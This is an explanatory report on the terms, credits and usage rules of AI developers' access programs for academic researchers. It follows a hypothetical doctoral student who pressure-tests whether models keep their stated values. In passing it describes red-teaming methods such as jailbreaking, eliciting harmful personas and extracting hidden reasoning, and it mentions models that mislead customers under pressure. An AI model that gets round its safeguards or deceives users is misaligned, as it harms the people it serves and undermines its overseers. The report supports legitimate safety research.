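# Terms and conditions of AI developers' access programs for academic researchers

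## What is a researcher access program, and which rules apply to its users?

In a researcher access program, an AI developer gives selected outside researchers something its other customers do not get, such as free use, early access to a model, or permission to test it in ways the developer otherwise forbids. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, run such programs. Many applicants study the models themselves by probing them, which means giving them inputs designed to reveal how they behave, including behavior the developer tries to prevent.

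Researchers depend on the developer because these models are closed. The developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on its own servers and sells access through an API, the interface through which a program sends text to the model and receives its answers. A researcher can download an open model and run it on a university machine for as long as the machine lasts, but every question to a closed model goes through an account that the developer can see and close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that, by comparison, people can use a search engine without an account and anyone can read the posts on many social media platforms. AI developers therefore have more control over who examines their systems than search and social media companies had.

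An ordinary paid account is easy to get and covers a good deal of research. Anthropic tells scientists that they can use Claude through its API as soon as they create an account, without contacting the company first. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, permit research, model evaluation and benchmarking, within limits that mostly concern training rival models. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern its API, customers own the answers they receive, and Anthropic may not train its models on them. OpenAI says in its *Sharing & publication policy* that it welcomes research publications about its API. Someone with a payment card can generally put ten thousand survey questions to a model, score the answers and publish the result without anyone's approval.

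### How the programs began

OpenAI released the full weights of its earlier model GPT-2, but in 2020 it offered the much more capable GPT-3 through an API instead. In a later comment to the US government, OpenAI said one reason was that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.

When OpenAI launched its API in June 2020, it described an academic access program for outside research on misuse, with partners at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. It had tens of thousands of applicants and was admitting very few researchers, giving priority to work on fairness and representation. In November 2021, it dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries (OpenAI, 2021). After that, researchers there needed a program only to get money or special permission. By March 2022, OpenAI was inviting researchers on topics "of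 particular interest to us" to apply for subsidized API credits (*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, OpenAI, 2022). These credits are prepaid or donated money that the holder can spend only on calls to one developer's models.

Anthropic let some researchers on safety and societal impacts use Claude from 2022, before the model was on sale. Later it took applications by email from people working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. It asked them for links to their professional profiles and two or three sentences about their plans (*How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*). By 2025 this had become the External Researcher Access Program, which Anthropic described as a high-volume source of free credits that could not provide access to unreleased models. OpenAI reopened applications to its revised credit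 program in February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI said in 2022 that it gave researchers access because outside research is vital to both its own and the public's understanding of its models. In the same document, it gave a reason to restrict access, reporting that it had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products. Developers respond to misuse with safeguards, including training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. They also forbid jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. This is a problem for researchers because a jailbreak attempt looks much the same whether the person making it wants to publish the flaw or exploit it.

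Developers also restrict distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI says it does this for safety, because distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The rule also protects OpenAI's sales, since it applies to models intended as substitutes for its own.

Longpre and colleagues suspected that companies also limit access to avoid bad headlines and lawsuits. They called researcher access programs an inadequate substitute for independent access because the programs were underfunded, too narrow in membership and too closely tied to corporate interests. Part of their evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it reflects what people in the field believed in early 2024 and doesn't measure how common the problems were.

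Longpre and colleagues based their remedy on the US Department of Justice's definition of good-faith research as testing meant to find or fix flaws and carried out so as to avoid harm. They extended the definition from computer security to any unwanted behavior of an AI system, and asked developers for two promises to people who do such research. The first is a legal safe harbor, under which developers would not sue researchers who follow stated rules. The second is a technical safe harbor, under which they would not suspend researchers' accounts, or would restore them on appeal.

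### Four kinds of access

Researchers get access to closed models in four ways. Each requires different paperwork in addition to the terms of service (the contract every account holder accepts) and the usage policy (the list of permitted and forbidden uses that the contract makes binding).

| Kind of access | What the researcher gets | Who typically holds it | Further documents |
|---|---|---|---|
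| Ordinary paid account | Public models at the listed price | Anyone eligible in a supported country | Terms for particular services |
| Credit grant | The same models, with some or all of the bill paid | Researchers at universities and nonprofits | Credit terms and program terms |
| Special approval | Unreleased models, or public models with relaxed safeguards | Safety researchers; specialists in fields such as computer security and biology | Extra terms, often after a check of identity or purpose |
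| Negotiated evaluator agreement | Whatever the two sides agree on | Government institutes, specialist nonprofits, a few university laboratories | An individual contract, usually with confidentiality clauses |

Under a credit grant, the developer pays for a researcher's use of its models. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits applications to nonprofits that do research and people with an active affiliation to an academic or other research organization, and the credits work only on publicly available models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for academic researchers* and Anthropic's AI for Science Program look similar, but their purpose is to help scientists use a model as a tool in their own fields. A biologist who uses Claude to analyze proteins has little reason to try to make it misbehave, and will seldom run into the rules that cause problems for people who study Claude itself.

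Special approval can give researchers early access to unreleased models or access to models with relaxed safeguards. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for API access to forthcoming models, including o3-mini, under a short set of extra conditions, the *Early Access Terms* (2024). Under verified access, a developer relaxes a model's safeguards after checking who the applicant is and what the work is for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* names two examples, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Neither program clearly covers research on a model's values. OpenAI also grants case-by-case exceptions to some of its prohibitions, and each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions.

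The fourth kind goes mostly to third-party evaluators, which are outside organizations that test a developer's models, usually under a negotiated agreement. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the nonprofit METR among the organizations that have tested its models. University groups occasionally negotiate access too. In an Anthropic pilot in spring 2026, METR and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), they saw only aggregated results, not the conversations. Ordinary accounts and credit grants don't give access to such data.

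### The documents one student accepts

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a model acts on its stated values under pressure. She will first ask the model whether it would, for example, mislead a customer to close a sale. She will then stage conversations in which a manager orders it to mislead the customer, or a user pleads with it for twenty turns, and count how often its conduct departs from its original answer. She chooses one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Her department has no budget for this, so she will apply for credits.

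She starts with Anthropic's terms of service, which she accepts in her own name because she has no legal authority to sign for her university. The contract makes her responsible for everything that happens under her account and obliges her to defend Anthropic if an outsider brings a claim over her inputs or over a breach of the usage policy. It caps most liability at a year's fees, but the cap does not apply to that obligation to defend. Anthropic can end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, and can suspend her sooner if it reasonably believes she has broken the rules.

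With the same click she accepts the usage policy, because the contract incorporates it by reference. According to Longpre and colleagues, violating the usage policy therefore violates the terms of service, and the company can respond by closing the account or going to court. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement likewise forbids customers to use the service in violation of the company's policies. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that a newer version took effect in January 2026. Anthropic's policy would still apply to her if she went through a cloud provider or authorized reseller, because it covers anyone who submits inputs.

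OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists 38 documents. Most of them, such as those on advertising or the ChatGPT Wallet, don't concern her, but OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) does, and it prevails over the main contract wherever the two conflict. So she can't learn which rules apply to her from the main contract alone. She also can't rely on a single reading, because the rules may change during her doctorate. OpenAI's changelog for its usage policies has 14 entries since February 2021, the latest from this October.

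She then applies for credits. If OpenAI approves the application, she accepts its *Service credit terms* (2026), under which she cannot transfer the credits and can lose them along with the account. OpenAI's review of her proposal and funding of her experiment do not amount to permission for the experiment itself. In its *Researcher Access Program application*, OpenAI says that it supports responsible safety research but that "researchers are still bound to our Usage Policies and other applicable OpenAI policies." It repeats this sentence in its FAQ for researchers who think their work got them banned, and directs them to an appeal form.

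Program terms, which apply only to members of a particular program, can impose more requirements than that. The fullest published example comes from the AI for Science Program, which our student would not join. Under its official rules (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic chooses recipients at its sole discretion. Recipients must have their institution's consent and take part in surveys and interviews, and they allow the company to use their names and photographs in its promotion worldwide, without a time limit. The terms of the recipient's own account still govern what Anthropic may do with the prompts and answers.

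A researcher who wanted to use an unreleased OpenAI model in 2024 also had to accept the early access terms. OpenAI limited this access to safety research and barred participants from sharing it. The company could read prompts and answers to enforce the terms, and could withdraw any feature without notice.

Confidentiality terms barely restrict her project as it stands. Anthropic's standard contract protects information that either side would reasonably understand as confidential, but it treats a customer's prompts and the model's answers as the customer's own. On its face, the contract lets her publish her transcripts, though perhaps not what an employee emails her about an upcoming product. A developer that showed her something nonpublic might want a separate confidentiality agreement or prepublication review, meaning a right to see, delay, redact or approve her findings before they are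 published.

These documents don't make clear whether she may run the second half of her experiment. She is plainly allowed to ask a model about its values, but pressing it to abandon them comes close to deliberately bypassing its guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, which Anthropic forbids without prior authorization. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't define the term in its usage policy. Its credit program invites proposals on how people could misuse its models and on "red teaming", which means attacking a system to find its flaws. An approved proposal may count as solicited testing, but the program page doesn't settle this and refers her back to the usage policy.

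## What do free credits pay for, and who gets them?

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives successful applicants up to $1,000 to spend on API calls. Anthropic's closest equivalent gave the same amount in 2025 and sometimes more. That is enough for a decent survey of a model's answers, but it runs out quickly if a study needs long conversations or a model that reasons at length before answering. Both companies offer far larger sums to scientists who use the models as tools.

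### OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

OpenAI says the program supports research on how to deploy AI responsibly, how to reduce its risks and how it affects society. It especially wants to fund people with little money or institutional backing, and it encourages early-stage researchers to apply from any country where it offers its API. OpenAI reviews proposals for relevance and fit with the program's priorities. To prevent fraud, it also checks that the applicant and the institution are genuine.

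OpenAI accepts applications at any time but reviews them only in March, June, September and December. Credits arrive four to six weeks after the review. A student who applies on April 1, just too late for the March review, may wait until August for credits.

The credits expire a year after OpenAI issues them, with no extensions. This is awkward for academic work because a journal's reviewers may ask for another experiment long after the first one is finished. A researcher who needs more credits has to submit a new application and describe her progress so far. One who changes universities has to do the same, because OpenAI does not transfer credits from the account and institution named in the original application.

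OpenAI now promises to email applicants after each review, and they can check their status online in the meantime. On an earlier application form, OpenAI warned that it would contact only the applicants it selected. OpenAI also asked for a budget, a timeline and examples of past research on that form.

OpenAI publishes two different lists of topics it wants to fund. Both include alignment, fairness, societal impact and misuse. The list on its grants site also includes robustness, interdisciplinary research and interpretability, which is the study of how a model works internally. Instead of those three, the list on its main website includes economic impacts, human-AI interaction, generalization and the combination of text with images, audio or video. Both lists were online in mid-2026, so an applicant can't easily tell which one the reviewers use.

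The difference matters a little for the student who wants to know whether a model acts on its stated values. Under alignment, the grants site includes the question of what objective, if any, a model is best understood as pursuing, which is close to her project. The main website has only a question about how to bring AI's objectives closer to human preferences, which is more about improving models than finding out what they do. OpenAI calls the questions on its grants site illustrative and welcomes others, so she could apply either way, but she has some reason to describe her project in the company's terms.

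### Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program

Anthropic's program is for a narrower group. Anthropic offers the credits for research on AI safety and alignment, and it describes the aim as lowering the barrier to entry. The program was still running in September 2026, when Anthropic directed alignment researchers to it in *How can I access the Claude API?*

The figure for the size of the grants is older. In its 2025 summary *Supporting External Safety Research*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed $1,000 in credits, "sometimes more", and noted that the standard usage policies apply. A forum post, *AI labs can boost external safety research*, gives the same amount and adds that Anthropic gave free API access to some grantees of the foundation Open Philanthropy.

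Anthropic says in *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* that it receives thousands of applications each month and reviews them on the first Monday. When alignment researchers still applied by email, Anthropic promised to reply within a few business days. The monthly review is slower than that but still much quicker than OpenAI's quarterly one. Anthropic also welcomes researchers from all disciplines to buy credits for their studies, but this helps only those who have funding.

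Anthropic recommends that research groups share one account and submit one application, then apply again if their needs change. A shared account makes the credits easier to manage, but one member's prompts could get the whole group suspended.

### Google, Cohere and companies without a program

Developers design these programs as they like. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that British and American policy proposals mentioned outside access but did not require it. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no funding or mentoring for outside safety researchers at Meta or xAI. Meta's leading models were then free to download, so researchers needed its help less, but xAI had released only an older model.

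Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* invites faculty, staff and PhD students in supported countries to apply to the Gemini Academic Program. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that reproduces technical documentation, showed the program still listed in June 2026. Besides credits, the program offers higher rate limits, which let researchers send more requests per minute or per day. Rate limits can hold up a large experiment even when there is money left. OpenAI handles rate limits separately from its grants. It tells grant recipients to request an increase, and those on its free tier must first register a payment card and accept a temporary $5 hold.

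Google has another program for Google Cloud, its service for renting computing power. According to Google's *Application guidelines*, academics submit a proposal with a cost estimate and usually hear back within six to eight weeks. In 2024, Google said the program was open to every academic field and that credits expired after 365 days. If a researcher already had a cloud account through her university, the university's negotiated contract with Google would continue to apply. That is an advantage over accepting a company's standard contract in her own name, as our student does with Anthropic.

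The Canadian developer Cohere gives credits for public-benefit projects and open science through its *Catalyst Grant Program*. The program's stated focus is education, healthcare, climate change and sustainability, but eligible topics also include bias, adversarial testing and whether models behave in line with people's values. Cohere considers applications on a rolling basis, lets recipients share the credits with collaborators at other institutions, and invites them to email if they run out. Researchers who work on AI safety must report any vulnerabilities immediately and send Cohere their papers and datasets at least four weeks before publication. It generally doesn't require approval of findings on other topics.

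### What $1,000 buys

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. They charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text a researcher sends.

Our student begins by asking the model about its values. She writes 40 questions and phrases each in 5 ways, for example as a customer or a manager might ask it. She collects 50 answers to each version because a model's answer to the same question often varies. That makes 40 × 5 × 50 = 10,000 calls. If the model writes 2,000 tokens per call, the total is 20 million output tokens.

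Each $1 in the price per million output tokens adds $20 to her bill, so $1,000 will cover the output on any model that charges up to $50 per million. List prices change often, so the calculation below uses illustrative round numbers, not any developer's actual prices. The top model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and the cheap one costs $0.20 and $1.

| Study | Top model | Cheap model |
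|---|---|---|
| 10,000 single questions, 2,000 output tokens each | $500 | $20 |
| The same questions, 10,000 output tokens each | $2,500 | $100 |
| 10,000 conversations of 20 turns each | $6,850 | $274 |

The first two rows leave out the cost of the questions, which is only about $10 for the top model if they average 200 tokens. The second row is for a model that reasons before it answers. Developers generally bill that reasoning as output even when they don't show it to the researcher, so she may pay for five times as much text as she receives.

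The third row covers the second half of her experiment, in which a simulated user pleads with the model for twenty turns. At each turn, the model has to process the whole conversation so far, which the developer charges for as input. If each user message is 100 tokens and each reply is 400, then by the twentieth turn the model processes 9,500 tokens of earlier conversation to answer a 100-token message. The full conversation uses 97,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output, which costs the student about 69 cents on the top model.

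Developers commonly discount repeated input, so a careful student could pay less. But even if all the input were free, the model's replies in 10,000 conversations would cost $2,000, twice the grant. At the undiscounted price, $1,000 pays for about 1,460 conversations, or 7 per version of each question instead of the 50 she had planned. If the model breaks its word about half the time, 50 conversations let her estimate the rate to within roughly 14 percentage points. With 7, the margin is about 37 points, which is too wide for her to say much about any single version.

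She could get useful results by asking fewer questions or averaging over the framings. She could also use the cheap model, but her findings might not apply to the most widely used model or the most capable one, which may behave differently under pressure.

The table also covers only the final run of an experiment on one model. She will first need trial runs to find out whether her questions work, and afterward someone has to score 10,000 answers. If she uses the top model to score them, it must read 20 million tokens of answers, which adds at least $100 for the single-question study, and she should still have people check a sample of its scores. To compare another developer's model, she will need a second grant or her own money, because the credits work at only one company. OpenAI's free credits don't cover sales tax on her usage, under its service credit terms.

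OpenAI is more flexible with the outside organizations it chooses to assess its models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI gives all third-party assessors API credits "as needed" and offers them payment, which some decline. It says the payment never depends on the results. These assessors do a different job from most academics, often on unreleased models and against a deadline, so they may well need more credits. But a university researcher with an equally expensive study has to fit it into $1,000 of credits or find other funding.

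### Larger grants for using the models

In July 2026, Anthropic offered up to $20,000 in credits for six months through its AI for Science Program, mainly for biology and other life sciences. By August it had raised the maximum to $50,000 per project and was looking for applicants in other sciences, according to its announcement. These included applicants with computing-heavy projects, such as its earlier work on the Riemann zeta function and protein design. At the illustrative prices above, $50,000 would pay for seven runs of our student's twenty-turn experiment.

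These are maximums, and the average grant may be much smaller. Some scientific projects also use a model far more heavily than a survey does. But one maximum is fifty times the other, and studying how a model behaves can also require a lot of computing.

The student could apply to the science program, which lists computer science among its fields. When Anthropic announced the program's expansion, it said that any researcher could apply. But its criteria for judging proposals include how much Claude would add to the work, along with scientific merit, the team's credentials and potential impact. A project that uses Claude to find a drug target fits those criteria better than one that tests whether Claude breaks its word. Participants must also follow the usage policy, and Anthropic says so specifically to researchers who ask about jailbreaking. The credits don't cover fine-tuning, which means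 training a model further on one's own examples.

Some of the program's restrictions matter more to scientists than to her. Anthropic screens every proposal for biosecurity risks. Biologists and chemists could use its Opus models for professional work but not its Fable models, because Anthropic blocked biology and drug development queries on Fable. Anthropic also excludes legal residents of several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. It may require selected applicants to sign an affidavit and a liability release within 14 days, and it can cancel the program at any time. Its total liability is limited to the value of the credits or $1,000, whichever is less.

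As with OpenAI's old application form, applicants who fail hear nothing. Anthropic says it gets too many applications to reply to them individually.

Developers award some credits through calls for work on particular problems. In a call on rare diseases, Anthropic offered biotechnologists and startups credits and access to its Claude Science product, hoping to speed up the development of treatments. It has also opened 10,000 subscriptions for scientists, with standard seats free for a year and larger ones at $15 a month. Only a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or someone of equivalent rank can register, but that person can add the rest of the laboratory.

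OpenAI's largest program for academics, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, also provides subscriptions. OpenAI launched it in July 2026 and aims to reach 100,000 researchers. R&D World reported that the program is part of a $250 million effort to support outside science through 2027. The $250 million also covers OpenAI's work with the US Department of Energy and a $50 million project with research institutions.

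Since November 23, OpenAI has offered approved applicants three seats on its Plus plan for up to 12 months, one for the researcher and two for collaborators. Applicants must be research faculty or postdocs who have published in the past three years in one of seven fields: biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary science, engineering, mathematics or physics. Psychologists and philosophers do not qualify by studying how models reason about ethics. Our student can't apply because she is a doctoral student, but she could join as someone's collaborator. A seat would help her write code and read papers, but she would need the API to run 10,000 automated conversations.

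Some universities distribute credits themselves. The University of Toronto Data Sciences Institute's *Claude API Credit Award* offered researchers up to $100,000 in 2026, to spend within 12 months, with a separate tier of up to $10,000 for programming projects. A committee at the institute reviews the proposals, and the institute adds no restrictions on use beyond Anthropic's terms. The institute suggests life-science workflows as examples, but under its rules a professor could propose a study of Claude itself. Each investigator must have applied for or won an outside grant as lead applicant in the past three years, so the award mostly helps people who already have a route to funding. OpenAI says it most wants its $1,000 grants to reach nearly the opposite group.

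### Larger sums for studying the models

Researchers can get more than the usual $1,000 in credits for studying models if they work more closely with a developer. According to the University of Chicago, Anthropic's Fellows Program provides about $15,000 a month for computing over four months, or about $60,000 in total, plus a weekly stipend of $3,850 for fellows in the US. In return, fellows work full-time with mentors from Anthropic on projects that fit its research priorities, so the program suits researchers whose questions already match those priorities. Over 80% of the fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers.

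OpenAI began a similar pilot in September 2026. OpenAI (2026) invited outside researchers to work until February 2027 on topics including robustness, ethics, safety evaluation and the oversight of AI agents.

The companies also pay for individual discoveries. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. From April to June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biological test questions. Participants in both schemes sign confidentiality agreements. These rewards can't replace a research budget because the companies pay only after the work succeeds, and a student would earn nothing for spending a year showing that a model's actions usually match its stated commitments.

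### When recipients become research subjects

Developers want to know how scientists use their products, and the science programs give them a way to find out. Anthropic requires recipients of its science credits to take part in surveys and interviews, which it conducts with its own tools. It may keep and analyze the interview transcripts, and may publish anonymized, aggregated findings from recipients' participation.

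OpenAI relies on usage data instead. It may study the applications and everything recipients share through their ChatGPT for Academic Researchers accounts, and may combine this with public data, which could presumably include the recipients' publications. It promises to publish only aggregated results without identifying details, and by default it doesn't train models on the data.

These studies could produce valuable evidence on whether AI helps science, and aggregating the data protects individuals from some kinds of embarrassment. But university ethics boards usually expect people to be free to decline to take part in research without losing anything, and these awards require participation. A scientist with unpublished ideas may also care more about what the company's staff can read than about what the company later publishes.

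OpenAI's FAQ for the Researcher Access Program lists no comparable condition. Apart from its rules for safety research, Cohere asks grant recipients only for an optional update on their work. The University of Toronto requires a short report and a presentation, but recipients owe these to the university.

### The programs compared

The table gives the latest terms available for each program. Where the date matters, it appears beside the figure.

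| Program | Amount and duration | Purpose | Models or services | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 for 12 months | Studying responsible deployment, risks and societal effects | Public models through the API | OpenAI, quarterly |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | $1,000, sometimes more (2025) | AI safety and alignment research | Public Claude models through the API | Anthropic, monthly |
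| Gemini Academic Program | API credits and higher rate limits | Academic research projects | Gemini models through the API | Google |
| Google Cloud research credits | Credits requested with a cost estimate; 365 days (2024) | Any academic field | Google Cloud | Google, usually within 6–8 weeks |
| Cohere Catalyst Grants | Credits for a project, with more on request | Public benefit or open science, including model safety | Cohere models through the API | Cohere, on a rolling basis |
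| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 per project (August 2026); previously $20,000 for six months | Using Claude for scientific research | Public Claude models, with limits for biology and chemistry | Anthropic, monthly |
| Claude team plan for scientists | Free or discounted seats for one year | Everyday scientific work | Claude subscriptions | Anthropic, after verifying the head of the laboratory |
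| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three Plus seats for up to 12 months | Using ChatGPT for research in seven fields | ChatGPT | OpenAI, in application rounds |
| University of Toronto Claude API Credit Award | Up to $100,000 for up to 12 months | Research workflows and programming | Claude through the API | University committee |

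## Which ways of studying a model do the usage rules forbid?

Researchers can ask a closed model about almost anything and publish its answers. They may need permission to try to make the model behave in ways it normally wouldn't, see reasoning that the developer hides, or train another model on its answers. Anthropic requires "prior authorization" for jailbreaking and for training any AI model on Claude's outputs. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" but lets researchers train small models that don't replace its own. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers from bypassing the safety features of Gemini models.

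Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026, and OpenAI's on November 20. The contracts are older. Google's terms date from March 23, 2026, and Anthropic's Commercial Terms were still dated June 17, 2025, when ConductAtlas captured them in October 2026. OpenAI seems to have replaced its May 2025 services agreement in January 2026, but its new usage policy still refers to a "Permitted Exception" in the agreement, so at least that part has probably survived.

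The table applies these documents to common research methods. "Unclear" means that a researcher could reasonably read the wording either way.

| Research method | Clause it touches | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a model about its values and scoring the answers | None | Permitted | Permitted as evaluation | Permitted |
| Testing whether its character survives pressure | Bypassing safeguards | Unclear; needs authorization if the character counts as a guardrail | Unclear; may be "unsolicited safety testing" | Probably permitted if the test seeks no harmful content |
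| Eliciting a persona that gives harmful help | Bypassing safeguards | Needs authorization | Forbidden without an exception | Forbidden if it bypasses safety features |
| Studying hidden reasoning | Extraction and reverse engineering | Unclear | Extraction forbidden; analysis of displayed text permitted | Unclear |
| Training a small model on another's outputs to see which traits pass over | Training on outputs | Needs authorization | Permitted unless the small model is a substitute for OpenAI's | Unclear; may count as replication |
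| Building an open model that people could use instead | Competing models | Needs express approval | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Comparing answers across several accounts | Multiple accounts | Permitted unless the purpose is to avoid detection or guardrails | Permitted with accurate details and within usage limits | Not addressed in the Gemini terms |
| Exposing a model to insults or threats | Cruelty to models | Permitted for research, according to Anthropic's announcement | No specific rule | No specific rule in the Gemini terms |

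### Testing a character under pressure

Developers train their models to have a character, meaning stable traits such as honesty or patience. Researchers test how stable these traits are by putting the model under pressure. Our student, for example, has a simulated user plead with the model to mislead a customer.

Anthropic forbids users to intentionally "bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" without authorization, and gives jailbreaking as an example. The student needs permission if Claude's honesty counts as a guardrail. "Guardrail" usually refers to a measure that stops a model from helping with something dangerous, and a white lie about a vacuum cleaner isn't dangerous. But if Anthropic trained Claude not to mislead customers, persuading it to mislead them arguably bypasses a restriction.

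Anthropic's June 2024 policy forbade bypassing restrictions only "for the purposes of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". A researcher who bypassed them to make a model lie to an imaginary customer could have argued that the lie harmed nobody. That argument is weaker now, because the current clause covers bypassing restrictions in general and mentions harmful outputs only as an example.

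OpenAI's wording is harder to apply. Its policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", alongside weapons development and gambling. It also allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this permission appears in the section on training rival models, so it may not override the ban on safety testing. This makes it unclear whether researchers may count how often a model misleads customers, since that is both an evaluation and a safety test.

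OpenAI probably intends its ban on "unsolicited" testing to stop attacks on its systems, not surveys, since it gives out credits for research on misuse. Enforced literally, the ban would rule out a large part of the outside research on whether its models are safe. Researchers bear the risk of guessing wrong about how OpenAI will apply it. The ban also depends on whether OpenAI asked for a test, but how dangerous the test is matters more for safety.

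Google's narrower clause protects features that "block harmful content". Pleading with Gemini to exaggerate a vacuum cleaner's merits probably doesn't bypass them. Google also lets customers choose their own safety settings, so a researcher can study Gemini with less filtering without bypassing any protections, though Google may want to review and approve applications with looser settings.

### Eliciting harmful personas

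Some researchers ask a model to play a malicious character, then check whether the character's values spread to its answers on other subjects. Much of this is ordinary role-play, and none of the three companies forbids villains. But Anthropic applies its bans on weapon designs, explicit sex and the promotion of extremism to all users and purposes. It makes exceptions for authorized security testing, clearly disclosed satire and some journalism, but not for research on how Claude itself behaves. A researcher can probably test whether Claude's villain favors dictatorship, but would need at least Anthropic's authorization to test whether the villain will help build a weapon.

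Anthropic's main reason for such rules is to prevent misuse. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) draws on cases the company saw over the past year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Preventing misuse is a good reason to require permission for research on jailbreaks that release dangerous information, because a method that works for a researcher will also work for a criminal who reads the paper. But it's a poor reason to require permission for the student's experiment, where the worst result is a dishonest sales pitch to a fictional customer.

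Her prompts could still set off an automatic filter. Anthropic notes in its policy that a block doesn't by itself indicate a violation, so she needn't treat one as a breach. But she would have to report blocked conversations as missing data, and if the filter mostly stops the harsher ones, her results will be skewed toward milder conversations.

### Training one model on another's answers

A researcher may want to train a small model on a large model's answers to see which traits carry over. If the large model flatters its users, the small one might learn to flatter too, perhaps even from answers that contain no obvious flattery. This is distillation, though on a small scale and for a different purpose than a competitor would have.

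Anthropic's usage policy requires anyone who uses outputs "to train an AI model" to get authorization, with no exception for small, private or noncommercial models. The company's Commercial Terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, cover only "competing AI models". But those terms also bind customers to the usage policy, so a researcher needs permission even to train a small model that she deletes the next day.

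The same rule could affect our student's budget. She has 10,000 answers to score. A cheap way to do it would be to have Claude mark a few hundred and then train a small classifier on those marks, but that is training an AI model on Claude's outputs. She can avoid the problem by having Claude mark every answer, which trains no model but costs more.

OpenAI restricts training only for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services". The restriction doesn't cover a small model built only to test whether flattery spreads from one model to another. For models that are substitutes, OpenAI forbids nearly every kind of help. Customers may not use its models to write the training tasks, score the rival model's answers or choose which data to keep, even if someone else does the training. A professor who uses an OpenAI model to grade practice answers for an open-source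 chatbot would probably break the rule.

OpenAI tightened this language in the October revision of its policy. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents the change as a clarification of existing restrictions, and OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) did already forbid customers to use outputs to develop models that "compete with our products and services". Those terms allowed two exceptions, which reappear in the agreement of May 2025 as the "Permitted Exception". Customers may train classifiers, provided they don't distribute or sell them, and may fine-tune models that OpenAI offers for the purpose. A classifier that spots broken promises hardly competes with OpenAI, so our student may not need an exception. If she did, she couldn't share the classifier with other researchers who wanted to check her scores.

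Google forbids customers from using its services to develop competing models. It also forbids them to "replicate any component of the Services". The small model in a flattery study doesn't compete with Gemini, but it may replicate part of it, because the experiment only works if the small model copies something from Gemini.

OpenAI's policy also applies its restrictions when someone later uses outputs from an evaluation to train a rival model, or supplies them for that purpose. If the student publishes her transcripts so that others can check her work, a company could download them and train on them. She has probably still kept to the rule, because she didn't supply them for that purpose.

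#### Does the reason fit academic work?

OpenAI's restriction on distillation depends on what the new model is for rather than how capable it is. A university may not use OpenAI's outputs to train a weak chatbot that it gives away as an alternative, but this clause lets it train a far more capable tool for a purpose OpenAI doesn't serve. If OpenAI's only aim were to keep capabilities from spreading without safeguards, one would expect the rule to depend on capability, so the wording fits the commercial motive better.

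The commercial motive applies to some academics, since a university that releases a good free model takes customers from OpenAI even if it makes no profit. The motive hardly applies to a student who trains a small model to measure a trait. Her results might even help OpenAI by providing evidence about what a model inherits from the one that trained it.

Anthropic's rule is easier to enforce because the company doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. It also covers much more research that doesn't threaten anyone's business.

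### Studying hidden reasoning

Our student would like to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but developers may hide some or all of it. Suppose a model promises never to mislead a customer and then misleads one on turn 15. She can't tell from the answer alone whether the model broke its promise knowingly or lost track of it. The written reasoning may not fully reflect how the model arrived at its answer, but it would give her more evidence.

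OpenAI forbids attempts to "extract protected reasoning through unauthorized access, reverse engineering, or circumvention of safeguards", but doesn't define "protected reasoning" in the policy. A researcher can analyze whatever OpenAI displays but may not try to extract the text it hides. She can presumably also ask the model why it gave an answer, since a plain question involves none of the forbidden methods.

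OpenAI put this ban in its section on training, which suggests that it worries about competitors copying its models by training their own on the reasoning. A student who reads a thousand passages without training a model doesn't pose that risk, unless she publishes them.

All three companies also forbid reverse engineering, a term that comes from ordinary software licenses. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement defines it to include "model extraction or stealing attacks" and attempts to discover the "underlying components" of its systems. Anthropic's Commercial Terms forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". OpenAI's explicit permission for evaluation counts against reading the term very broadly. On such a reading, it would cover almost all research on closed models, because researchers study what a model does to learn how it works. OpenAI also makes an exception where its restriction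 would conflict with the law.

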